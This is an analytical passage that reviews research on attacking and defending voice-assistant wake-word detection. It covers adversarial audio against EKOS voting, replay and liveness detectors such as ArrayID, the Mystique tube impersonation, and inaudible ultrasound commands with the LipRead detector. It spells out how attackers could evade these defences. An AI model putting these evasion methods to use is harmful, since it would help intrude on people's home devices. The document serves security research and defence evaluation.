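| All three low bands, 0–2,900 Hz | 9 of 9 | 100% |

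Every filter includes a low band, so a perturbation below 2,900 Hz reaches every possible model while using just over a third of the spectrum. It may still fail to fool a model, because the model also receives an unaltered high band. But the low bands carry more of the information in speech, so a model probably relies on them more.

*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) combined several ways of processing sound into a detector for attacks on short spoken commands. The attacks that the detector missed had more of their perturbation at low frequencies than those it caught. The paper concludes that attackers could evade the detector by concentrating the perturbation in the frequency range of human speech. That detector worked differently from EKOS, so the result is only a hint about where an attacker might start against EKOS.

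A recording of someone saying "Alexa" easily passes the slicing defense, because it contains the word in every band. Ahmed and colleagues suggest adding liveness detection, which decides whether speech came from a person who is present or from a loudspeaker.

### Drawing the models at random

The random choice of filters and architectures should make it harder to prepare an attack in advance. Suppose an attack fools a share q of all the combinations, and five devices each draw one independently. The attack wins at least three votes with probability

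10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| Share of combinations fooled, q | Success against one random model | Success against a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 94% |

The vote roughly halves the success rate of an attack that fools 30% of the 36 combinations, but it raises the success rate of an attack that fools 80% of them, or about 29. As the researchers argue, an attacker has to fool all 36 to be certain of success, but few attackers need to be certain.

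EKOS therefore depends on keeping q well below one half. Only differences between the models can lower q, since random drawing alone has no effect on it. An attacker can raise q by using a louder perturbation, which can fool more combinations.

Repetition also favours the attacker. If the devices draw new models between plays, an attack with a 16% chance of success per play has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten plays. If the models stayed the same, an attack that failed once would probably keep failing, apart from chance differences between plays. So random drawing protects best against an attacker who gets only one or two attempts, and an attacker whose song is on a household's playlist gets many more.

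Jabbeen and colleagues tried a related idea in SpotOn. Each device shuffles the features of a recording in an order set by its own secret key, and its model trains on features shuffled the same way. An attack developed on one device should then fail on another. This worked well against their black-box and grey-box attacks but not against a white-box attacker, and a manufacturer would have to train a different model for every device it sold. EKOS can reuse one collection of models in every home. It also draws a new set of models from that collection while running, so an attacker who has all the parameters still doesn't know which models are voting.

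### White-box attacks on files

Ahmed and colleagues tested slicing against an attacker who knew the filters and models. The attack, projected gradient descent, changes a sound in many small steps that raise the target word's score, and trims the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit ε. To attack the vote, the researchers added up all the models' scores and optimised the total. They tried a plain version, one that used masking to hide the perturbation, and a room-aware one that averaged over 20 simulated room responses.

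They ran each version against one, three and five sliced models, with five random selections for each number. For comparison, they attacked a single full-spectrum TC-ResNet8 model, the most robust of their ordinary models. The perturbation limit ε ranged from 0 to 0.05, as Ahmed's 2024 thesis shows. If the loudest possible sample has the value 1, as is usual, the largest perturbation was 5% of full scale.

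The attacker needed a larger perturbation to reach a given rate of false activations against three models than against one, and a still larger one against five. The room-aware attack caused fewer false activations than the other versions when the perturbation limit was low, probably because a single perturbation had to work in many rooms.

This is the best evidence that slicing and voting make an attack harder, because the attacker knew the defence and the audio was not played over the air. But it measures only what this particular attack required. Adding up the models' scores is a crude way to win a vote, since a model already certain of the target word can dominate the total while contributing only one vote. An attack that ignored the two models hardest to fool and targeted only the other three might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

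The experiment also doesn't show how much of the increase comes from slicing. Ahmed and colleagues compared a vote of sliced models with one ordinary model, but not with a vote of five ordinary models under the same attack. An attacker facing five ordinary models with different architectures would also have to satisfy several conditions.

### Why masking stops helping the attacker

An attacker who uses masking hides the perturbation near the loudest frequencies of the original sound, such as a vowel's strong peak at 500 Hz.

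Slicing the spectrum makes perturbations useless at many of the frequencies where speech would hide them. A perturbation around 500 Hz, for example, can't change the output of a model that receives only 1,650 to 2,900 Hz and 6,000 to 8,000 Hz. To fool that model, the attacker has to add sound at frequencies where a vowel may be too quiet to cover it. Ahmed and colleagues found that the masking attack on EKOS in effect became the plain attack, because its perturbation was too loud for the original sound to hide.

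Like the *Dompteur* filter, slicing pushes an attacker towards sound that people can hear. But it needs no model of human hearing, since it only withholds some of the loud frequencies from each keyword model. Both defences are weaker when nobody is home to hear the noise or nobody finds it suspicious. The researchers didn't test how noticeable the perturbations were to listeners.

The models were trained and tested on one-second recordings of spoken words, but the attacker described in the paper hides commands in music. A single voice leaves much of the spectrum quiet at any moment, while a dense pop song spreads drums, cymbals, guitars and vocals across most of the six bands. This would give an attacker more places to hide a perturbation from people while still reaching every model. The defense's advantage over a masking attack may therefore be smaller for music than for speech.

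### The same attacks over the air

For a test with real loudspeakers and microphones, the researchers made 90 attack sounds with the plain method and 90 with the room-aware method, all aimed at a vote of five sliced models. They played the sounds in the laboratory and recorded them on the laptops, phones and other devices from their earlier experiments. The attacker had prepared for the exact models and filters used, but the researchers assigned these to the devices at random and repeated the evaluation ten times.

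The table shows accuracy, the share of attack sounds for which the system still output the original word. Higher figures are better for the defender.

| Attack | Single devices | Average single device | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29% to 39% | 34% | 47% |
| Room-aware | 34% to 49% | 40% | 54% |

The vote did better than any single device against both attacks, but it was still wrong on 53% of the plain attacks and 46% of the room-aware ones.

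Not all of the improvement came from the defence. In simulation, the same attacks had reduced accuracy to zero. Playing them through a loudspeaker brought accuracy back to about a third on a single device, before any vote. The vote then combined devices on which the attack had already failed for physical reasons. An attack that remained more effective when played over the air would leave fewer correct votes to combine.

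The room-aware attack was expected to work reliably through the air, but accuracy was higher against it than against the plain attack. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their simulated rooms differed too much from the real one, that the simulations left out effects such as microphone distortion and noise, and that an attack that succeeds on average can still fail in a particular place. With only 90 sounds per attack, the difference could also be due to chance. Either way, the experiment didn't test EKOS against an attack that reliably works through the air.

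Accuracy also doesn't measure how often the attacker got the intended word. If a sound aimed at "stop" makes the devices output "left", the answer is wrong but the attack has still failed. The voting results suggest this happened often. If each device is right 34% of the time and errors are independent, at least three of five are right only 22% of the time, so a strict majority vote should do worse than a single device. The measured accuracy of 47% makes more sense if the wrong answers were scattered over several words, so that two correct votes were often enough to win.

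The 53% and 46% figures are therefore upper limits on the attacker's success. The attack may not have caused some of those errors, because sliced models also misclassify ordinary speech recorded across a room.

The researchers then replayed the attack sounds while EKOS drew new filters and architectures and took votes among three, five and seven devices. Every device was more accurate than in the first test, and the vote again outperformed the single devices. This shows that an attack prepared for one set of models is less effective against another.

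Ahmed and colleagues didn't report testing EKOS against an attacker who expects the random draw. That attacker could optimise the perturbation for an average over many filters and architectures, just as expectation over transformation averages over rooms. The perturbation would probably have to be larger, but it would also fool a larger share of the combinations, and once that share passed one half, voting would start to help the attacker.

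### Ordinary words through a partial spectrum

A single sliced model makes more mistakes on ordinary speech because it receives only part of each word's spectrum. In simulated rooms, a vote of five sliced models was on average six percentage points more accurate than the individual models and made half as many errors. This implies an error rate of roughly 12% for one sliced model and 6% for the vote. The vote was about as accurate as the same models without slicing.

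This is a larger gain than voting brings without slicing. Five copies of TC-ResNet8 with the full spectrum made about a fifth fewer errors than one copy, so slicing evidently makes the models' mistakes more varied than different positions in the room do. The sliced models still make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the vote would be wrong about 1.4% of the time instead of 6%.

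In the laboratory, slicing the spectrum preserved accuracy on ordinary words mainly when more than three models voted. A household with only a speaker and a phone could run several models on each device, but models on the same device would share a microphone and its noise.

None of these tests used a commercial wake word. Amazon did not train its models to work with missing bands, so the researchers couldn't add slicing to the Echo speakers in their other experiments. The sliced models had to tell apart short words such as "yes" and "left", and nobody has reported how often they would mistake "Alex" for "Alexa" with most of the spectrum missing.

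### Moving the edges of the filters

EKOS can also randomly shift the edges of each filter by up to 200 Hz in either direction, so the attacker can't know exactly which frequencies will get through. Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect on genuine speech by simulating a single speaker with four or seven microphones and one model per microphone.

| Keyword model | Fixed edges, 4 microphones | Fixed edges, 7 microphones | Shifted edges, 4 microphones | Shifted edges, 7 microphones |
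|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-ResNet8 | 91.3% | 87.3% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| TC-ResNet14 | 92.1% | 93.0% | 78.6% | 77.2% |
| TC-ResNet2D8 | 90.2% | 87.5% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| DS-CNN-M | 89.2% | 89.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| Random mix of models | 89.2% | 89.1% | 79.2% | 84.8% |

Shifting the edges reduced accuracy to between about 75% and 86%, probably because the shifts can remove much of a narrow band. The lowest band normally runs from 0 to 750 Hz, but raising its lower edge and lowering its upper edge by 200 Hz each leaves less than half of it. The models had also learned to recognise words through filters with fixed edges, so training them on shifted filters might recover some of the lost accuracy.

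TC-ResNet2D8 lost less than five percentage points, while TC-ResNet14 lost 13 to 16. TC-ResNet14 is the most accurate model with fixed edges, but it trails the best option by seven to eight points with shifted edges.

The security benefit of shifting the edges is much less clear than the loss of accuracy. In the white-box tests with shifted edges, attacking several models again required a larger perturbation than attacking the ordinary model. The researchers argue that shifting adds further uncertainty for the attacker, but they concede that their evaluation could hardly capture this. They leave the shifts as an option for users who prefer robustness to accuracy. On these figures, that option is hard to recommend for a speaker that people use every day.

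The table also covers only genuine speech. Ahmed and colleagues didn't report attacks on the version that a manufacturer could most easily sell, which has all its microphones in one speaker. Those microphones receive almost the same sound, so nearly all of the protection would have to come from slicing and varied architectures.

### Evidence since 2022

It remains unclear whether anyone outside the original team has repeated the slicing experiments or designed an attack specifically against EKOS. Ahmed restated the same results in 2024 without adding a new attack. Several later papers cite the system, including *Robust Wake-Up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles* (2023), the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), and *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023), which deals with attacks that delete parts of the voice spectrum.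 These citations alone don't show that anyone tested EKOS again. SpotOn's review of earlier defences doesn't discuss it.

Ahmed and colleagues released their code and a set of wake-word recordings, so other researchers could run the missing experiments. The most useful would be an attack that averages over all 36 combinations of filter and architecture, first using the full spectrum and then only frequencies below 2,900 Hz. Running the same attack on ordinary models that vote would show how much protection slicing adds beyond voting.

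## Telling a loudspeaker from a human mouth

A plain recording of someone saying "Alexa" can get past filters, votes and sliced models, but it still has to come out of a loudspeaker. Liveness detection decides whether speech came from a loudspeaker or from a person who is present, so it can reject the recording whatever words it contains.

Three other tests are easy to confuse with liveness detection. Speaker verification compares a voice with a registered user's. Synthetic-speech detection checks for traces of a speech generator. Adversarial-audio detection, as in *WaveGuard*, checks for signs that someone altered a sound to mislead a model. The table shows how each test would treat four sounds if it worked perfectly.

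| Sound | Liveness detection | Speaker verification | Synthetic-speech detection | Adversarial-audio detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger in the room says "Alexa" | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| A loudspeaker plays a recording of the owner | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A loudspeaker plays a clone of the owner's voice | Rejects | Accepts if the clone is good | Rejects | Accepts |
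| A loudspeaker plays a song with a hidden perturbation | Rejects | Rejects, unless the perturbation also imitates the owner | Accepts if the singer is human | Rejects |

Liveness detection covers every attack in the table that uses a loudspeaker, and the designer doesn't need to know how the attacker made the sound. Better voice cloning shouldn't weaken it much, since a recording of the owner is already a nearly perfect imitation. But it accepts a stranger speaking in person, whom only speaker verification would catch.

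A liveness check also can't stop accidental activations by people in the room. If someone at the kitchen table says "Alex" and the keyword spotter detects "Alexa", the check correctly accepts the live voice. But it can stop activations by a television. At the rate Dubois and colleagues measured for recorded media, four hours of television would wake a device about four times. A perfect liveness check would cancel all of these activations, though it would also refuse a genuine user who speaks through another device.

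### What a loudspeaker does to a voice

A person's vocal cords produce a buzz, and the throat, mouth and nose strengthen some of its frequencies and weaken others. A loudspeaker converts an electrical signal into sound by moving a diaphragm, usually a cone, back and forth.

*Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the two sources as filters. If x is the command, a person produces h_user · x and a loudspeaker produces h_dev · x. The air and the room then multiply either sound by another factor, h_air. The microphone receives only the product, so a detector has to recognise the effect of h_dev without knowing x or h_air.

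A small loudspeaker weakens low frequencies most. To play 100 Hz as loudly as 1,000 Hz, a cone has to move 100 times as far, and a phone has no room for such movement. The air sealed behind the cone acts as a spring, and the two resonate at a particular frequency. Well below that frequency, the output falls by about 12 dB each time the frequency halves. If a small loudspeaker resonates at 480 Hz, a 120 Hz tone from a man's voice comes out about 24 dB too weak. People still understand the words because the higher harmonics remain.

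Weak bass also changes how the power decays from low to high frequencies. For example, if a live voice has 80% of its power below 500 Hz and a loudspeaker removes nine tenths of that power, only 29% of the remaining power is below 500 Hz. A detector can look for this flatter distribution even when the person's voice is unfamiliar.

Both clues depend on the loudspeaker being small. A television with a subwoofer can reproduce 120 Hz well, and it is one of the devices an attacker is most likely to use. The room can also weaken bass, as a small loudspeaker does. In the earlier example of a single wall reflection, a 114 Hz tone reached the microphone 9.5 dB weaker than it would have without the wall. A detector with one microphone can't easily distinguish this loss from that of a small loudspeaker.

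Mouths and loudspeakers also spread sound differently. A voice leaves through the mouth and nose, the lips keep changing the size of the opening, and the head blocks some of the high frequencies from travelling behind it. A simple loudspeaker radiates from one cone of fixed size, and a larger loudspeaker may send low and high frequencies from cones several centimetres apart. Several microphones can measure differences in this pattern that one microphone can't.

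The differences are small at a normal distance. At 1 m, a ring of microphones 10 cm across directly receives only the sound that leaves the source within an angle of about 6 degrees. At 2.4 m, the angle is about 2.4 degrees. Reflections bring in some of the sound that left in other directions, but they make the measurement depend on the room.

### One microphone

Muhammad Ejaz Ahmed and colleagues presented Void in 2020. It needs only one microphone, so it could work on almost any device. Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2023) note in *Tubes Among Us* that Void calculates 97 features from the recording. These features describe how power is distributed across the spectrum, and a single classifier uses them to decide whether the speech is live. Void's developers kept the design simple to make it fast and light.

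Meng and colleagues rebuilt Void and tested it on two collections of recordings. For their own collection, 20 people spoke 20 commands, such as "OK Google" and "Turn on Bluetooth", at distances of 0.6 to 2.4 m. Fourteen phones, tablets, laptops and loudspeakers then replayed the commands from the same positions, giving 10,241 live recordings and 22,539 replays. Void classified 98.81% of the recordings in this collection correctly, with an equal error rate of 1.78%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of replays accepted as live equals the share of live recordings rejected as replays.

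The other collection, ReMASC, comes from different researchers. Meng and colleagues used 12,023 of its recordings, made by 40 people, about half of them indoors and the rest outdoors or in vehicles. Void's accuracy fell to 84.37% on these recordings, or about one error in six, compared with about one in 84 in the first collection.

An error rate of one in six is far too high for a device that people use every day. The fall is consistent with the weakness of a single microphone, since Meng and colleagues also showed that moving the smart speaker to another room drastically changed the low-frequency spectrum of the same command. But the two collections differ in people, equipment, noise and location, so the room may explain only part of the fall.

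### From two microphones to a ring

With two microphones, a device can compare two versions of the same sound. The loudness and the words affect both recordings equally, so they cancel when the device divides one by the other. CaField, a 2019 system by Yan and colleagues, uses this comparison, which they call a fieldprint:

fieldprint = log(y₁ / y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the strengths of the sound at the two microphones at a given time and frequency. The method works when someone holds a phone near the face in a fixed position. It works poorly beyond about 40 cm, because the difference between the two paths changes whenever the person moves.

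In tests by Meng and colleagues, CaField correctly classified 77.99% of their own collection and 82.44% of ReMASC. The first figure is weaker than it looks, since labeling every sound a replay would have been correct 69% of the time. The comparison also puts CaField at a disadvantage, because it was not designed for a speaker across the room.

Meng and colleagues proposed ArrayID, which uses the ring of microphones found in many smart speakers. Suppose two microphones sit 10 cm apart on opposite sides of the ring. If a person stands in line with them, one microphone is 10 cm closer to the person than the other. If the person walks a quarter of the way around the device, both microphones are equally far away.

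With four evenly spaced microphones, the spread of their distances to the person, measured by the standard deviation, stays the same whichever direction the person is in. When the person is in line with one microphone, the four distances differ from the distance to the centre by −5, 0, +5 and 0 cm. When the person's direction is midway between two microphones, the differences are −3.5, −3.5, +3.5 and +3.5 cm. The standard deviation is about 3.5 cm in both cases. In a simulation with six microphones and a source 1 to 3 m away, it varied by less than a thousandth of a centimetre.

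To turn this into a clue about the source, Meng and colleagues assume that the sound weakens exponentially on the way to microphone k:

yₖ = C · e^(−α dₖ) · s

The sound leaving the source is s, the distance to the microphone is dₖ, and α describes how strongly the air absorbs the sound. The factor C is the same for all the microphones. They define the array fingerprint A as the standard deviation of the logarithms of all the yₖ. Since C and s add the same constant to every logarithm, they drop out, which leaves

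A = 0.434 · α · σ_d

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the distances and 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of e. Because σ_d hardly changes as a person moves around the speaker, they conclude that the fingerprint mainly reflects the source.

### Why the formula doesn't explain the results

The formula shows why a ring of microphones is better than a pair, but not how ArrayID could tell a mouth from a loudspeaker, because the original sound cancels out. Meng and colleagues argue that α still contains information about the source, since they treat it as depending on the sound. At ordinary loudness, however, α depends on the frequency and the state of the air, so a mouth and a loudspeaker in the same place should have the same fingerprint at each frequency.

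The absorption is also tiny at this scale, roughly 0.03 dB per metre at 4,000 Hz, or 0.003 dB over the array's 10 cm width. The formula omits a much larger effect, the weakening of sound as it spreads out. For a source 1 m away, spreading makes the sound about 0.9 dB stronger at the nearest microphone than at the farthest. At 3 m the difference is about 0.3 dB, so the fingerprint should depend on distance after all.

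ArrayID could still work for reasons the formula leaves out. Meng and colleagues say later in the paper that neither a person nor a loudspeaker is a single point, and that this makes their sounds differ between microphones.

The program's calculation also differs from the formula. It divides each microphone's spectrogram below 5,000 Hz into a grid, adds up the magnitudes in each cell, and takes the standard deviation of these sums across the microphones without first taking logarithms. Suppose two microphones record magnitudes of 10 and 12 in one cell. If the source is twice as strong at that frequency, they record 20 and 24. The standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, whereas that of the logarithms would stay the same. The program's fingerprint therefore includes the ordinary spectrum of the sound, which Void also examines.

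The mouth changes shape from one speech sound to the next, so the program averages the fingerprint over time. It reduces the result to 40 numbers, then adds features that describe the spectrum below 1,000 Hz and features from the nearest microphone and the one opposite. A small neural network with three hidden layers then classifies the sound as coming from a loudspeaker or a human mouth.

ArrayID was more accurate than Void in all four comparisons on the researchers' own recordings when both used the same type of classifier. The choice of classifier also mattered, since ArrayID with a decision tree reached 96.35%, less than Void with its best classifier. The results on ReMASC are stronger evidence for the array. ArrayID classified 97.78% of those recordings correctly and made about one seventh as many errors as Void.

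### New rooms, people and loudspeakers

ArrayID's headline accuracy is 99.84%. For that test, Meng and colleagues trained the system on half of their collection, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. ArrayID wrongly accepted 13 of the 22,539 replays and wrongly rejected 40 of the 10,241 live commands. At that rate, it would reject about one command every 13 days from someone who gives 20 a day.

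This is a favourable test because the same people and loudspeakers appear in both halves. The researchers therefore changed one condition at a time.

| What changed | People tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 99.84% |
| Distance from the array | 4 | 99.41% to 99.66% |
| Direction the person faced | 10 | 99.31% to 100% |
| Room | 10 | 99.30% |
| The person or attacker walked around | 10 | 98.2% |
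| 45 dB of background noise | 10 | 98.8% |
| 65 dB of background noise | 10 | 86.3% |
| The person was missing from the training data | 20 | 92.97% |

An unfamiliar room hardly affected the system, but with unfamiliar people its errors were more than 40 times as frequent as in the headline test. Accuracy stayed above 95% for 11 people and fell to 74.53% for one. A household with frequent guests should therefore expect much worse performance than in the headline test. The researchers reported only overall accuracy for this test, so it is unclear how many of these errors would let an attack through and how many would refuse a guest.

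They also tried adding a new user's live commands to the training data, together with replays of other people. The system then rejected 99.68% of replays of the new user. This is practical for regular residents, but the test counted only replays, so it doesn't show how often the system would reject the new user's live speech.

The result for a new room also needs some caution, because the replays came from a single phone, and phones were among the easiest devices to detect. Testing in a new room with a large television or a good loudspeaker would be more informative.

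The most important gap is in testing on loudspeakers absent from training, because a manufacturer can't record every model an attacker might use. Meng and colleagues report results for individual devices, but the system had trained on examples from each of them. Trained on a tenth of the collection, it wrongly accepted 0.58% of replays overall, 3.15% of those from a SoundHot portable speaker and 4.14% of those from a Megaboom.

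The SoundHot and the Megaboom replayed the voice of the same single participant, so the system had few examples of either loudspeaker to learn from. But four other devices also replayed only one participant each, and the system missed less than 1% of the replays from each of those. The sound quality of the two loudspeakers or that participant's voice may therefore have contributed to the higher error rates. Leaving that participant out of training also removed every example of both loudspeakers, so that test can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar voice from that of unfamiliar loudspeakers.

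The researchers' replay method may also have made the replays easier to detect. They recorded the live commands with the microphone array, then replayed the samples from where the person had stood. If they replayed the array's recordings, as the description suggests, the replays contained the room's echoes twice. A classifier could learn to recognise this double echo instead of the loudspeaker. An attacker using a cloned voice or a recording made close to the person would produce only one set of echoes.

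Noise is a more immediate problem in a kitchen. The classifier was trained at 30 dB of noise, and at 65 dB it misclassified about one in seven recordings. The researchers used steady white noise. A conversation or a television could be harder to handle, because sound from another mouth or loudspeaker would reach the array at the same time as the command. The researchers leave strong noise and other talkers to future work.

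### Perturbations and corrected loudspeakers

Meng and colleagues also tested ArrayID on attacks that changed the sound itself, using the hidden voice commands of Carlini and colleagues and VMask, which adds a perturbation to fool speaker verification. ArrayID detected all 100 attempts of each kind, though a true miss rate of up to about 3% could still produce a perfect score. The result supports the main attraction of liveness detection, which is that it can reject an attack without information about how the attack works.

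A modulated replay attack is harder to detect because the attacker corrects the recording for the loudspeaker's distortions before playing it. Wang and colleagues developed this attack in 2020 against detectors that use one microphone. The correction can make the spectrum nearly match that of live speech at the microphone it was made for, but the differences between what each microphone picks up remain.

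In this test, ArrayID detected all the corrected replays from an Amazon Echo, 97.29% from a Xiaomi phone and 92.74% from an iPad. It missed about 130 of the iPad's 1,791 attacks. The researchers suggest adding another detector designed for modulated attacks. The attacker did not try to imitate a person at several microphones at once, so the figures don't show how well ArrayID would resist such an attack.

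### Liveness detection after a wake word

A keyword spotter has to decide within about a second, and it may have only one word to examine. The 20 commands in the ArrayID tests each lasted less than three seconds on average. "OK Google" was the only wake phrase among them, and Meng and colleagues didn't report separate results for it. "Alexa" is shorter than most of those commands and leaves less sound to average, so the device might have to wait for the request that follows to decide reliably.

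ArrayID took 0.12 seconds on a desktop computer for six microphones and 0.38 seconds for eight. Meng and colleagues suggest moving the calculation to the manufacturer's servers. That would have the same privacy drawback as Amazon's cloud verification, and the device would have to upload several microphone channels instead of one.

Developers outside these companies also can't easily repeat the tests on a commercial speaker, because owners of an Echo or a Google Home can't access the recording from each microphone. Meng and colleagues instead used two development boards of similar size. They expect the results to hold for commercial speakers, but a speaker's case and sound processing could change the small differences that ArrayID measures.

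Unlike a second keyword model, liveness detection can examine any speech, so it could also check follow-up requests that Alexa accepts without the wake word. An attacker who plays a command while Alexa is accepting these requests would still need to make the loudspeaker pass for a person. Like the other checks that follow an activation, liveness detection can't help when music keeps the assistant from detecting the wake word.

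Other systems use evidence beyond what the assistant's microphones record. Some use a sensor that the owner wears, while others send out ultrasound or radio signals to detect mouth or body movement. These methods avoid some of the uncertainty in a sound recording, but they need extra equipment or a device that keeps sending signals. Void and ArrayID need only microphones, so they are easier to add to an ordinary assistant.

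### A live voice through a tube

Mystique, the attack in *Tubes Among Us*, needs no loudspeaker. The attacker talks through a plastic tube, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, much as the throat and mouth do. A suitable tube can make a speaker-identification model mistake the attacker for someone else. Shimaa Ahmed and three of her co-authors on that paper also developed EKOS, the voting system with sliced models.

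Ahmed and colleagues targeted a system that first checks whether a voice is live and then identifies the speaker. They observe that spoofing detectors assume a fake voice must come from a digital loudspeaker. Their tube breaks that assumption because it changes the voice entirely in the air, before the sound reaches a microphone.

In a study with 14 participants, attackers speaking live through a tube succeeded 61.61% of the time, compared with 6.2% when people tried to imitate the target without one. The researchers also report that an attacker could use tubes to impersonate 500 people. The victims didn't have to sound like the attacker to a human listener, because the attack only had to fool the model.

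The researchers tested five spoofing detectors. The best one recognised every ordinary recording as live but flagged only 23% of the tube recordings. If the detector and the speaker-identification model failed independently, and these rates applied to the same attempts, about 47% of attacks would get past both. Imitation alone succeeds far less often, even without a detector.

The detector was right that the tube recordings were of a person speaking, but it was a mistake to assume that a live voice must be genuine. Combining liveness detection with speaker verification stops ordinary strangers and ordinary replays. Mystique gets past both checks because the voice is live and the model identifies it as the owner's.

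Mystique is less of a threat to a home assistant than one might expect from these numbers. A visitor can wake Alexa by saying "Alexa" without a tube, so the attack matters only when the assistant reserves some functions, such as purchases or door locks, for a recognised voice. The attacker must also be able to speak to the microphone and have repeated access to the identification model to choose a suitable tube. Under the threat model, the attacker has full control over the surroundings, which is more realistic during a call to a bank than in someone else's living room.

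None of the five detectors used a microphone array, so the results don't show whether Mystique would fool ArrayID. The end of a tube radiates sound differently from a mouth, and an array might detect the difference. But ArrayID was trained to distinguish people from loudspeakers, and a tube is neither. Adding tube recordings to its training data might help it detect the same kind of tube, though an attacker could change the shape.

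ArrayID can also identify speakers, and Meng and colleagues report 99.88% accuracy in telling their 20 participants apart. They trained and tested it on different recordings of the same people, none of whom was trying to imitate another. The result is therefore not evidence that its speaker identification would withstand Mystique.

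## Detecting commands carried by ultrasound or light

An attacker can make a voice assistant record a clear "Alexa" that nobody in the room hears by sending the word as ultrasound, which is sound above about 20,000 Hz, or as a beam of light. The microphone turns either one into an ordinary voice signal. Filtering inaudible frequencies out of the recording doesn't help, because the recorded speech is at normal frequencies.

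A defence can look for traces left in the recording when the microphone converts ultrasound or light into a speech-like signal, compare recordings from several microphones, or block the ultrasound or light before it reaches the microphone.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

In the tiny microphones of phones and smart speakers, sound moves a thin membrane, which changes an electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of hearing, and a converter turns the rest into digital samples. Ideally, the output would be proportional to the incoming sound x. Real microphones and amplifiers also add a small amount of its square:

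y = a₁·x + a₂·x²

Here a₁ is the ordinary gain and a₂ is much smaller. The squared term has little effect on normal speech, but with strong ultrasound it can create new, lower frequencies.

Suppose the attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f in step with a voice signal m. This is amplitude modulation, which AM radio also uses. Then

x = (1 + m) · cos(2πft)

x² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

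y after the low-pass filter = a₂ · (½ + m + ½m²)

The filter removes everything near the carrier frequency f and near 2f, including the linear term a₁·x. The remaining signal is proportional to ½ + m + ½m². The ½ is constant and makes no sound, m is the attacker's voice command, and ½m² is a trace that ordinary speech doesn't leave. When m is 0.2, the trace is 0.02, a tenth as strong as the command.

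A digital low-pass filter cannot block the command because it works on samples taken after the microphone's membrane and amplifier have squared the signal. The squaring produces a copy of the command at voice frequencies, so a filter that removed it would remove genuine speech too. The analogue filter before the converter also acts after the squaring. It removes the ultrasound, which is the clearest evidence of the attack, and leaves the copy.

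The squaring also helps defenders, because halving the ultrasound's pressure at the microphone reduces the recovered voice to a quarter of its strength. Any loss in the ultrasound, measured in decibels, is therefore doubled in the recovered voice.

### DolphinAttack

In the best-known demonstration, *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested seven speech recognition systems on phones, computers, a watch, an Amazon Echo and a car. Inaudible commands worked on nearly all of them, at distances from 2 cm to 1.75 m. The Echo responded to both its wake word and commands from up to 1.65 m.

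Song and Mittal at Princeton reached similar results at about the same time, in work described in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). Their paper, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reports 80% success against an Echo at 2 m and 100% against an Android phone at 3 m. Nirupam Roy and colleagues had already shown that microphones can record ultrasound as audible sound.

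Noise interfered less with wake words than with longer commands. In simulated street noise of 75 to 85 dB, an Apple Watch responded to 90% of inaudible "Hey Siri" attempts but only 30% of attempts to turn on airplane mode. An assistant that wakes but misunderstands the command still starts recording, so protecting the wake word matters even when the rest of the attack fails.

Results depended mostly on the hardware. Two iPhone SEs of the same type behaved alike, while different iPhones running Siri varied widely. An iPhone 6 Plus never recognised the silent command and woke only when the ultrasonic loudspeaker was 2 cm away. Some ordinary microphones evidently resist these attacks much better than others. Zhang and colleagues recommend designing microphones that suppress ultrasound, though this helps only people who buy new devices.

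One suggested defense for existing devices is a classifier that looks for differences between recovered and ordinary speech, especially between 500 and 1,000 Hz. It correctly classified all 14 recordings in a small test. A classifier with only 81% accuracy would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 14 right, so the test shows little more than that a difference exists.

### The trace below 50 Hz

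Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, a paper with the same title as Song and Mittal's, built a detector called LipRead around the m² trace. A single vowel tone shows where to look for it. Suppose m is a 120 Hz tone whose strength A changes as the speaker moves through a word. Squaring it gives

m² = ½A² + ½A² · cos(2π · 240t)

The second term falls at 240 Hz, where a real voice also has a harmonic. The first term rises and falls only as fast as the loudness of the speech, so it lies at very low frequencies. A human voice has almost no energy below 50 Hz, so a signal there that follows the speech's loudness suggests that the microphone squared an ultrasonic signal.

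Measuring the energy below 50 Hz isn't enough, because fans, air conditioners and wind also produce it, and an attacker can make the trace fainter by sending a weaker signal. LipRead therefore also checks whether this energy rises and falls with the strength of the voice's fundamental frequency, since a fan's hum wouldn't be expected to follow the syllables of "Alexa".

LipRead's third clue is a lopsided waveform. The trace, ½m², is never negative, so adding it to the voice signal can only raise the wave. If the voice signal swings between 0.5 and −0.5, the trace moves the peaks to 0.625 and −0.375. LipRead compares the sizes of the largest positive and negative peaks, which are usually about equal in genuine speech.

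The detector combines the three measurements and sets one boundary between normal and suspicious values. An attacker who adds low-frequency noise to disguise the rhythm raises the total energy below 50 Hz, which is also suspicious. The researchers tried about 4,000 altered signals, most of them with random noise, to find one that kept both measurements low.

The evaluation of LipRead, an attack detector, used recordings of five hours of genuine commands and seven hours of attacks. LipRead caught 98% of the attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Loud household noise caused more false alarms but hardly changed the share of attacks LipRead caught.

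The 97% figure overstates how well LipRead would work in a home, where attacks are rare, because more than half of the recordings were attacks. If the results apply to that mix, LipRead flagged about 4% of genuine commands. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would then have nearly one refused each day, and almost every alarm would be false.

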